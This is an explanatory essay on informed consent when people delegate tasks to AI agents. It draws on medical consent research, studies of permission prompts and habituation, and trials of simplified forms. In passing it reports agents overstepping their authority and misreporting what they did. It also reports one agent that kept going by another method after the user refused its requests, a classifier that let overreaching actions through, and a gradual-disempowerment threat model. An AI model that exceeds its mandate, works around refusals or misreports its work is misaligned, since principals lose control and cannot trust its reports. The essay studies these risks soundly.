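# Teach-back, decision aids and layered disclosure in consent to AI delegation

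## Handing a task to an AI agent and what consent to it requires

Consent to AI delegation is a person's agreement to let an AI system act for them, such as by sending their messages, spending their money or signing things in their name. People usually give it by tapping "Allow" under a line or two of text, which doesn't show how they understood the text. Medical consent forms have had the same problem for decades. Medical researchers, and later online privacy researchers, have tried several remedies and tested many of them in trials. They have shortened the forms, put summaries above the full detail, and let people review and change their permissions later through a website. They have also built decision aids, which lay out the options with their benefits and harms, and tested teach-back, in which a patient explains a procedure in their own words and the clinician corrects the gaps and asks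 again. Whether these remedies would work for AI systems depends on what a person hands over with a task and what it means to agree to that.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, rather than only answering questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as usually built from a general-purpose model, tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and code that connects them, which lets the system pursue a goal with much less human help. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes only those that can make consequential decisions without continuous user input. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes the human as setting the ends and the system as choosing the means, whereas older software followed steps its user specified. For example,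 a user can ask an agent to book a flight home before a daughter's recital, and to reschedule a dental appointment if it clashes with the flight, without opening either website.

The principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from agency law, which covers people such as brokers and lawyers who act for others. In the United States, the principal bears the consequences of what a human agent does within the authority granted, including mistakes and judgment calls the principal would not have made. Cheong and colleagues deny that AI agents fit this legal role, partly because the firms that train, host and package the model all shape its behaviour alongside the user, so the rule does not automatically apply to them. In practice the principal may still bear the loss, since the money leaves the principal's account.

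A mandate defines an agent's powers and limits, the data it may see and how long its authority lasts. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper with no experiments, Ferreira (2026) treats revocability as part of a mandate and distinguishes the mandate from ownership. Revoking a mandate ends the agent's authority to act for the principal, while switching the agent off is a separate power that a vendor may hold.

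In a handover, a principal gives an agent a mandate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work, for which the parties need clear boundaries. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, describe the arrangement as revocable, limited authority for an automated proxy to use privileges that the account holder already has, so it creates no new rights. Those privileges can still be extensive, because they may include everything a person can do from inside their own bank account.

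Delegating a task also gives the agent discretion, which no permission screen lists. Instructions in everyday language leave most of the method open, as Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agent use, identified 23 kinds of failure in them, such as agents overstepping their authority or misreporting what they did, and asked 73 experienced users to rate these failures. Participants rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. People who had never met a particular failure but thought it plausible also rated it harder to notice than people who had met it. The study collected users' ratings rather than measuring what they actually catch, and the posts came largely from communities of programmers. If the ratings are roughly right, a principal who poorly understands the delegation at the start cannot count on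 later supervision to make up for it, especially when the supervision varies with time and fatigue, as software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

### The household-bills mandate

In a hypothetical case, a household authorizes an AI assistant to read its email and bank account, pay bills of up to $400 each and $2,000 a month in total, and sign supplier contracts of up to 12 months. The terms are short and the numbers are clear.

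Now suppose the assistant finds a cheaper electricity tariff and signs up for a year. The old supplier bills the family $180 for leaving early, and the assistant pays because the amount is under $400. All of this is within the mandate. If the new contract also has an exit fee and the family moves house in month five, they pay again. The payment limits also don't cap the total the assistant can commit the household to. A year's contract at $190 a month comes to $2,280, which is more than the whole monthly allowance, though each payment is well under the limit. If the principal revokes the mandate in the second month, the assistant can't sign any more contracts, but those it has already signed remain in force.

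A missed deadline is harder to foresee because it results from something not being done. If the water company overcharges by $120 and allows 30 days to dispute a bill, someone paying by hand might have questioned the total. The assistant pays on the due date, and the principal notices the error in a bank statement seven weeks later. The mandate allowed the assistant to pay bills but did not require it to question them. Even the spending limit can cause harm. In a month of high bills, the assistant could reach its $2,000 limit on the 24th and leave the home insurance premium due on the 28th unpaid.

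The user's inbox holds letters from a doctor and a school as well as invoices, and the people who wrote them never agreed to let an AI system read them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the question of whose consent governs effects on people outside the original authorization as unsolved. The paper also notes that one request can set off a cascade of sub-actions across other services and agents, so consent without a clear scope can spread to parties the user never meant to deal with. Asking permission at every step may not solve this, since people got used to clicking through cookie banners on the web.

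Looser instructions make the problem worse. Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, a post on a European Commission forum, imagines a user who tells an assistant to "handle my inbox for the week". The assistant judges one message urgent and replies, committing the user to a financial arrangement. The user nominally authorized that reply but did not make the decision. A forum post carries little authority, but the example is a good one, and the household-bills mandate has the same gap even though its instructions are more specific.

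A principal could repeat every term of that mandate and foresee none of these outcomes. Recall, the ability to repeat a stated fact, is different from grasp of consequences, the ability to say what an authorization would lead to in a new situation. A family that may move in the spring needs grasp of consequences far more than recall.

### The elements of informed consent

Informed consent is a voluntary authorization by a person who has received and understood the information that matters to the decision. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) give the fullest analysis of the idea for our purposes in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their book on the history and theory of informed consent. They report broad agreement on five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. They also warn against treating the list as a definition, because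 it grew out of malpractice law and hospital routine.

A surgeon who needs an operation she has performed many times can give well-informed consent without being told anything. For everyone else, understanding usually starts with disclosure, and the practical question is how much to disclose. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*, limit the duty to material information, meaning what a reasonable patient needs in order to decide among the alternatives. By that test, the household's approval screen should show exit fees but not the name of the payment software. Agents pose a particular difficulty because their providers, unlike clinicians describing an operation, may be unable to say in advance what a task will involve. Cheong and colleagues cite a finding that the computing used on the same coding task varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same model.

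In Faden and Beauchamp's account, consent requires substantial but not complete understanding. A 2015 systematic review of clinical trials, *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, divides understanding into comprehending the information and appreciating its relevance to one's own situation. The family about to move house may comprehend "contracts of up to 12 months" without connecting it with the move.

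The sources differ slightly on voluntariness. Faden and Beauchamp ask for a substantial absence of control by others, whereas the review rules out persuasion as well as coercion. The review's stricter wording would cover much ordinary interface design, such as an app that keeps asking for bank access until its user gives in. Competence means the ability to perform a particular task, so a person may be competent to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one. Similarly, a person could be competent to give an agent a mandate to sort receipts but not one to sign contracts.

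Authorization is the element of consent that matters most when handing over a task, and people easily mistake something weaker for it. Faden and Beauchamp argue that people authorize when they use their own authority to give someone else the right to act, and take on some responsibility for what that person then does. They must also understand that they are doing this. A patient who goes along with a doctor's orders has assented, or merely submitted, but has not authorized the treatment. A principal who thinks the "Allow" button is just a step in installing an app, like choosing a language, has not authorized anything in this sense either, however clear the text above the button.

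Consent can still cover a broad mandate. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorize a physician to make all treatment decisions. Likewise, a principal can leave every bill to an assistant, as long as they understand how much that choice covers.

Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research. They mention "hiring an agent" among the everyday acts that a broader concept could cover, but they deny that the term has historically had that meaning. Applying it to AI agents is therefore an extension. The effort a consent procedure requires should also be proportionate to the stakes, which are lower for an electricity contract than for an operation.

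### A valid signature and an understood authorization

Faden and Beauchamp's most useful point for AI handovers is that "informed consent" has two meanings, and consent can meet one without meeting the other. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others intentionally authorizes something. The second, which they call effective consent, is whatever satisfies the rules of a legal system or an institution.

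Consent can be legally valid even when the person giving it doesn't understand what they are agreeing to. Under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information in it, even if the actual patient did not. Informed agreement can also fail to be legally valid. In one hypothetical case, a nineteen-year-old who is well informed and has long prepared for the decision agrees to give a kidney to her twin sister. Her consent is legally void because the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one, even though she has authorized the operation as fully as anyone could.

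Institutions lean towards effective consent because they can check it from records of signatures and disclosures, which don't show whether the person understood. Professional habits seem to have followed. Beauchamp and Faden's entry reports a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what informed consent meant. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient's permission or agreement, and most appeared to think it meant explaining things to patients. Similarly, a tap on "Allow" may well satisfy a provider's terms of service even if the principal understood nothing.

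Faden and Beauchamp propose a way to compare sets of consent rules. Other things being equal, one set is better than another if it produces more understood authorizations, wrongly rejects fewer of them, and lets through fewer that the person did not understand. In the household case, a principal who knows exactly what the assistant may do could fail a badly worded quiz about it, and another could memorize the three limits and pass without knowing that exit fees exist. Faden and Beauchamp set no minimum success rate, and they accept that cost, efficiency and people's welfare also count in the choice of rules. Other philosophers dispute whether valid consent requires understanding at all, which bears on whether an assistant should ever refuse a handover.

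### Gradual disempowerment

Poorly understood handovers may matter beyond the individual household. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They argue that these societal systems serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both sources of influence weaken, and those who hold back from using AI lose out to competitors. Losing influence in one area can also weaken it in others, since economic power can be used to gain political and cultural influence. On their account, this loss of influence can continue even while each AI system follows its local instructions, so aligning individual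 systems is not enough to prevent it.

An assistant that follows the household's wishes exactly still takes over comparing suppliers and complaining about a bill. If the household recognized this and wanted it, there is little to object to on grounds of consent. If not, the assistant's faithfulness offers no protection, because the household has handed over control without realizing it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, connects such individual cases to a larger risk. It suggests that teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, and that if the people in those teams have ceded their judgment, important work could drift away from human values.

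Informed consent is at best a partial remedy. The incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe also affect people who understand them, so a busy household may understand every consequence of the mandate and still approve it. Their paper makes an argument about these incentives but does not measure them.

### How to read the trial results

Much of the evidence on consent techniques comes from randomized trials, which assign people by chance to the new method or the usual one, so that a later gap between the groups reflects the method or luck. The mean difference is the gap between the groups' average scores, say 6 points on a 100-point quiz (the example results in this paragraph are invented). When trials use different quizzes, reviewers divide each gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, to get a standardized mean difference. A 6-point gap with a standard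 deviation of 15 gives 0.4, and a common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large. For yes-or-no outcomes, the risk ratio is one group's rate divided by the other's, so if 60 of 100 people pass a check with the new method and 40 of 100 with the old, it is 1.5. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. If it includes 0 for a difference, or 1 for a ratio, the data are compatible with no effect. Certainty of evidence is the reviewers' grade, usually from high to very low, for how far to trust an estimate given the flaws and disagreements in the trials behind it, and a large effect can have very low certainty.

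## What people understand when they approve AI agents' actions

The household-bills mandate is a standing permission, granted in advance and valid until someone changes the terms. Many agents also ask for approval while they work. Much of the published data on how people respond to these requests comes from Claude Code, an Anthropic programming agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer.

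Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A user who tires of this can choose "don't ask again" or write a rule that always allows a certain kind of command. Such rules can allow much more than their wording suggests. Permission to run Python, a common programming language, lets the agent do nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some system commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules for Python or something similar. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

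In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. In this "auto mode", a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the riskier actions and blocks or allows them. When an action is blocked, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, which people use for much more than programming. Users of auto mode authorize a process for deciding which actions to allow, and may never see the individual decisions.

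Other designs exist, mostly as proposals. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions and compared them with five commercial agents. They found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic proposals and the commercial products.

### One approval prompt, step by step

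Suppose the household narrows its mandate so that the assistant must ask before it signs anything. The assistant has found the cheaper electricity tariff and prepares a tool call, which is an instruction to another program that names an action and its details. This call would submit the new supplier's sign-up form with the family's address and a 12-month term. The software that runs the assistant finds no permission rule that covers the call, so it pauses and shows a box with the question "Allow the assistant to submit a form on the supplier's website?" and three buttons, "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". Someone presses "Allow once", and the software sends the form.

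The prompt in this invented example names the action and the website. It omits the 12-month term, which the software could have copied from the tool call, and the old supplier's $180 exit fee, which may be in a contract that the assistant never opened. Only the family knows about its plan to move in the spring, so no prompt could include it unless the assistant had asked.

The click proves that somebody pressed the button while those words were on the screen. That may be enough for effective consent, but the record would be the same whether the person had weighed the exit fee or thought the form only requested a quote. "Always allow" proves even less about any particular action, since it covers forms the assistant has not yet filled in, perhaps including one that renews the contract.

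### What users say they understand

Software practitioners should understand permission prompts better than most people. *Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 of them in the summer of 2026 and a later survey of 115, recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim them and 20.6 percent approve by default. Some look mainly at one part of the request, such as the file name.

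Of the 115 respondents, 73.0 percent said they fully understood their agents' behaviour. Yet 62.6 percent said they doubted agents' accounts of what they were doing, so at least a third of the sample gave both answers. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at more length, described their understanding as partial or absent. One said they understood only the output and what they could observe. The study did not test anyone's understanding, and people usually overestimate their own, according to the paper.

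The survey is more informative about preferences. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read than write, and 58.9 percent would never give one access to email or other personal information, which is the first access the household-bills mandate grants. Interviewees also described permissions that allowed more than they had expected. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued using a different method. This person could not tell whether the new method complied with the refusals.

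Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied people with less experience of agents. They had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks, with mock documents and a test email account. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student a draft. On scales from 1 to 5, the students' wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others, and chance would very rarely produce such a difference. Trust was also lowest for the email task, at 3.10. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of that task.

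Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret": people accept that the agent did the work competently but regret that it acted without their approval. The email also received the lowest success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the unease may have been about the email itself. The researchers suspect that people reacted this way because the email was irreversible and reached another person. High stakes alone did not produce the same reaction, since students were relaxed about the agent picking the right version of a graded assignment. But they could still check that choice before submitting anything, and the researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways.

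One student had explicitly told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The student may not have foreseen that the agent would send the email straight away, or may have known and wanted a last look. The study's data do not show which, because nobody asked the students to predict what the agent would do. The students did rate how well they had understood what it was going to do, and those ratings did not differ significantly between tasks, even though how much they wanted the agent to seek approval differed sharply.

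Past experience may help people foresee trouble less than one would hope. Mittal and colleagues first asked their 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together their cases covered 14 of the 23 kinds on the researchers' list. Participants later read short scenarios, and for every kind of failure, at least some recognized it from their own experience. For example, nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had encountered it. A principal trying to think of what could go wrong with a mandate is in much the same position as these users before they saw the scenarios.

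Understanding a plan also gives limited protection if the agent then does something else. In 11.5 percent of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues extracted from Reddit, the agent departed from what was expected, including plans the user had approved. This is a share of complaints rather than a failure rate, and the ranking of failures on Reddit was unrelated to how often the 73 users had experienced them.

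### Approval rates and habituation

People approve nearly everything that agents ask about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and the company's August 2026 post put the figure at 97 percent. Neither figure shows that users are careless, because if 97 percent of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent. A test of whether people are paying attention has to include a request that they ought to refuse.

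Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was preparing to replace manual approval with that classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and might have been more careful if their own code had been at risk. Even so, these limitations probably don't fully explain the low refusal rate.

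Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests has repeatedly found that reading them made no difference, and the next one looks the same. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier research that found the same effect with computer security warnings, and a third of its own respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar.

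More prompts can therefore lead people to scrutinize the important one less. Even someone who reads every prompt may not understand much more, because each one describes a single step. The household would see twelve reasonable monthly payments for its year-long electricity contract, but not the total.

Habituation in these studies concerns attention, which is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension. Anthropic recorded whether testers approved the dangerous command, but not why. A tester who approved it may not have read it, may have read it without understanding it, or may have decided that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

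Experienced users also supervise agents differently. The Decoder, reporting on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, says that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5 percent of the agent's work steps to about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints the study's caution that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Interrupting the agent works only for failures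 that people notice, and they may miss many of the severe ones.

Users push back more when an agent asks them to approve something larger. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve and how, which gives users more to disagree with. Some of these rejections are probably requests for a better design and have little to do with risk, but they at least suggest that people read plans.

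*Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance stopped less overreach than either approval of each action or automatic review by a model. The rules could have spared participants the prompts, but they mostly chose "ask", which sent the decisions back to the prompts, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when these came up.

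Automatic approval avoids fatigue, but the system must still determine what the user agreed to. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone too far, and the classifier let 17 percent through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Any approver, human or automatic, has to infer what such a brief instruction permits.

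### How well models judge when to ask

An agent that asked only when it mattered would spare its principal most of these prompts. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested ten AI models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios independently, and the models matched their majority label in 50.6 to 73.4 percent of cases. The students agreed only moderately with one another, so the majority label is a rough standard.

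Agreement with the students was a poor measure of the models. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for certain words, such as those suggesting risk, and it matched the students more often than eight of the ten models did. The benchmark contains 48 pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. The rule changed its answer in only 9 of those pairs. The models shifted in the expected direction in 46 to 71 percent of them, so they were responding to at least some of the features that should matter.

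The models in the benchmark responded strongly to whether the user had requested the action, and less consistently to whether it could be undone. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, though the students in *Assistant or Actor?* seemed to care a great deal about this when the email went to a professor. The comparison is loose because the benchmark tests each feature in only a few kinds of situation, but an agent with these models' habits might well send the email without asking.

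Models also asked the user less often when they did a task themselves than when they judged a proposed action described in text. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and always gave the model a way to ask the user a question, yet every model's rate of asking fell. The rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent. The cause is unclear because the two set-ups differed in several ways, including that the model doing the task had to come up with the action itself. Even so, a provider that tests its agent only by asking what it would do could badly overestimate how often the agent will check with the user.

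When a model stopped to ask, Pochampally always replied with the same "yes" to go ahead. This settled 97.5 percent of simple permission questions, and the model then acted. It settled only a third of questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't tell the agent whether to send something now or on Monday. An approval button has the same limitation whenever the agent asks the user to choose between options.

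Clear rules made a large difference. When given a written policy that determined the right decision, three of the models chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97 percent of the time. This is encouraging for mandates that software can check, though someone still has to think of the right rules.

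## Simplified consent forms

Approval prompts usually give people too little information to make a decision, while consent forms for medical trials give them far too much. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) reports that forms for the late-stage COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged over 8,000 words. It also cites estimates that the average consent form requires a US eleventh-grade reading level (about age 16), while 54 percent of US adults read below sixth-grade level. Researchers have been testing rewritten forms as a remedy since at least 1969.

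### What a simplified form changes

Most rewrites shorten the form, use more common words, put the most important points first and break up the text with tables or pictures. Emanuel and colleagues simplified a 21-page form that a drug company had used in a stroke-prevention trial. They removed repetition, put the risks in tables and added a timeline of clinic visits. A firm of specialist editors made smaller changes, such as replacing "reimbursed" with "getting paid back".

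Researchers usually measure reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which converts a text into an American school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula only counts words and syllables, so a text can get an easy grade and still be wrong or incomplete.

In the United States, the federal Common Rule covers federally supported research on people. Since 2019, its revised version has required consent information to "begin with a concise and focused presentation of the key information" that would help someone see why they might or might not want to take part. The rest of the form must also do more than list isolated facts.

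The current advice on meeting this requirement is a draft, *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent*, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in March 2024 and amended in February 2025. It recommends a summary of no more than a few pages, with the main risks on the first page if possible and each topic in its own box. It also suggests asking which aspects of a study people are likely to find unfamiliar or unexpected. By that test, a summary of the household-bills mandate should mention exit fees before it explains that the assistant pays bills.

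The draft is not binding. In 2022, the FDA proposed a matching rule for the drug and device trials it regulates but never finalized it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The Common Rule may also change, since HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a revision of it.

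### A large average effect from a minority of successes

Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed 54 interventions tested in randomized trials up to September 2010. Twenty-two of these were changes to the consent form. The reviewers could pool 11 studies of forms, which gave a standardized mean difference in understanding of 1.73 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.47), more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. But only 9 of the 22 changes (41 percent) produced a statistically significant improvement in understanding.

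Both figures can be right if a few trials found very large gains and most found little. Results did differ sharply across the pooled studies, and the reviewers attribute 97 percent of that variation to something other than chance. The pool also excluded studies that published too little data, and nearly all of those found no significant gain. The gains in raw scores were small too. The review lists before-and-after-style comparisons for 21 of the changes, and the median gain over the comparison group is 3 percentage points.

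Two trials in the review had very different results from similar changes. Campbell and colleagues (2008) gave some of their 146 healthy volunteers a simplified colour booklet at seventh-grade level. This group averaged 85 percent on the quiz, against 64 percent for the comparison group. Davis and colleagues (1998) replaced a college-level form with a seventh-grade booklet that had graphics and included changes patients had suggested. Their 183 participants scored 58 percent with the booklet and 56 percent with the original.

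The difference between the two trials may come from their comparison texts, since Davis and colleagues used an ordinary consent form as their control and Campbell and colleagues did not. Realism can't explain it, because both trials asked people to imagine joining a study. Controls varied across the whole review. One trial's comparison group read a form that the researchers had already simplified to eighth-grade level, which leaves less room for improvement. Some comparison groups received no form at all, which probably inflates the gain. The quizzes ranged from 8 questions to 80, and some let people look up the answers.

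Whether consent was real or imagined matters more across all the trials. The eight pooled studies with imagined consent gave an effect of 2.23. The three with real consent gave 0.57, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.06 to 1.19). Researchers tested seven of the 22 changes on people deciding about a real study, and only one produced a significant gain. That change, tested in a trial with 44 new mothers, required one group to opt out of a study rather than opt in, which did not simplify anything.

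The forms also seemed to matter more when people read them alone. The pooled effect was 2.6 in seven studies with no member of the research team present, and 0.33, not clearly different from zero, in two studies with someone present. Two studies are very few, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. But wording plausibly matters more when nobody is there to explain it, and people usually approve an AI agent alone at a screen.

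Other methods were also unreliable. Extended discussions with staff significantly improved understanding in three of six cases, and quizzes with corrected answers did so in one of three.

### Shorter forms in larger trials

*A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger test with real patients. It took place within START, a trial of whether people with HIV should begin treatment immediately or wait. The researchers randomly assigned 77 clinics to a standard consent form and 77 to a concise one about a third as long. Right after signing, 4,229 people in 21 countries answered a survey.

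The main question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early, and the correct answer was by a random method, like flipping a coin. With the standard form, 82.0 percent of people answered correctly, compared with 80.2 percent with the concise form. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics, the concise form was ahead by 0.75 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3.7 to 5.2. They had set out to show non-inferiority, which means that the concise form is not worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The concise form met this standard because the lower end of the interval, −3.7, was within the margin of 7.5 points.

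Grady and colleagues list several earlier, smaller trials that also found no significant improvement, including a 2010 test of a short form by Stunkel and colleagues. The earlier trials of modified forms that Grady and colleagues discuss had between 44 and 317 participants each, too few to rule out a modest gain or loss.

A concise form that does no worse than a long one is still useful because it takes less time to read. At an average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute, START's long form would take about 25 minutes and its concise form about 8. Nobody timed the participants, and anyone who skimmed the long form would have saved less time with the concise one. Fewer people found the concise form too long (10.7 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for the long form). But the concise form did not help with the problem that consent research set out to solve, since with either form about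 one person in five joined the trial without knowing that chance would decide their treatment.

Several things may explain why understanding did not improve. The concise form was much shorter but only about one school grade easier, partly because sponsors and review committees worried about giving people less information. Staff also explained the study in person, which usually took an hour or more at almost half of the clinics and could well have outweighed any effect of the form. Understanding varied far more with education than with the form: 73 percent of people who had not finished high school answered the main question correctly, compared with 93 percent of those with postgraduate education. People also did better at clinics that always posted them the form before the visit, but the researchers did not assign clinics to do this at random, so those clinics may simply have been better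 run.

"No worse" also depends on what the survey covers. The concise form's risk section had 211 words, compared with 616 in the standard form. It left out a warning that someone at home or at work might notice the HIV medicines and guess the diagnosis. For a person who has told nobody, that could be the most important risk. A 16-question survey would detect the omission only if one of its questions covered the warning.

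Emanuel and colleagues changed the reading level more. They randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of three forms online and imagine being a patient invited to join the stroke trial. The long form was the company's original, the medium one was the researchers' rewrite, and the short one followed the FDA's draft template for a key-information summary. The table compares these forms with the two from START.

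| Form | Words | Reading grade | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, standard | 5,927 | 10.3 | 13 of 16 (median) |
| START, concise | 1,821 | 9.2 | 13 of 16 (median) |
| Stroke trial, long | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% (mean) |
| Stroke trial, medium | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% (mean) |
| Stroke trial, short | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% (mean) |

Readers of the medium form clearly did better than readers of the other two, and readers of the short form did no better than readers of the long one. The drug's most common risk was correctly named by 31 percent of those who read the long form, 68 percent of those who read the medium form and 57 percent of those who read the short one. Since the medium and short forms were almost equally easy to read, the gap between them probably comes from detail the short one left out. Its readers seem to have noticed this to some extent, because 14.5 percent wanted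 to know more about the study's procedures, compared with 2.9 percent of the long form's readers. But between 93 and 96 percent of every group felt well informed, so feeling well informed did not show how much people had understood.

The experiment's conditions were more favorable to the forms than real life would be. Participants knew that the researchers would assess their comprehension, and timers on each page encouraged them to read it all. They had no illness, and nobody talked them through the study. The researchers also tested the short form on its own, although the FDA designed the template as an introduction to a full form. The result is compatible with START's if plain wording helps more than brevity does, but the booklet by Davis and colleagues lowered a college-level text to a seventh-grade reading level and improved scores by only 2 points.

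### Forms rewritten by language models

Simplifying a consent form by hand takes skilled editors, but a language model can do it in seconds. Early tests mainly assessed the text. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review of this research, describes a test in which ChatGPT-3.5 described six operations more completely and accurately than surgeons' own paperwork did, though neither reached the recommended reading level. In another, which used forms from 15 American academic hospitals, GPT-4 lowered the median reading grade from 13.9 to 8.9. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality* found that ChatGPT's forms for plastic surgery were about three grades easier to read, without the model being asked for a particular level.

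Later work checked whether simplification preserved the content. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* used ChatGPT-4o to simplify liver-surgery forms from seven South Korean institutions. The new versions scored better on two Korean readability measures, but the seven liver surgeons who judged them gave them lower ratings for description of risks and overall impression. These results show that a form's readability score can improve while experts judge its disclosure to be worse. They don't prove that patients would have lost anything important, because surgeons may value detail that patients can do without.

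The household-bills mandate shows how this can happen. The sentence "The assistant may sign contracts of up to 12 months, and leaving one early may cost you a fee" is at about grade 7 by the Flesch-Kincaid formula. Deleting everything after the comma improves the score to below grade 4 but removes the warning the household most needs.

These models are old, and current ones would probably lose less. Even with a better model, finding out whether readers understand more requires testing them. According to the review, the studies in plastic, oral and general surgery did not show that patients understood more. A provider that uses a model to simplify its mandates should at least have someone compare the result with the original, limit by limit, before anyone relies on it.

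### Wording a mandate

The household-bills mandate is already short and plain, so cutting it further would achieve little. It needs a few more sentences, about the consequences that might make someone hesitate:

> The assistant can sign contracts for up to 12 months. If you move or change your mind, you may have to pay to end a contract early. Turning off its permission will not cancel a contract it has already signed. It pays bills when they are due and may not check whether they are right. It can read all your email, including letters about your health or your children.

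This takes about 17 seconds to read. The second sentence could prompt a family planning to move to think about exit fees. The trials above don't show whether it would, because they all concerned medical research.

Keeping such a text short may be harder than writing it. Review boards commonly insist on standard passages, which Emanuel and colleagues report average 463 words and read at an eleventh-grade level. A provider's lawyers could similarly want to add paragraphs about liability and data protection, which help make the consent legally effective. If those paragraphs come first, the family may never reach the sentence about moving.

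## Layered notices and label-style summaries of an AI agent's mandate

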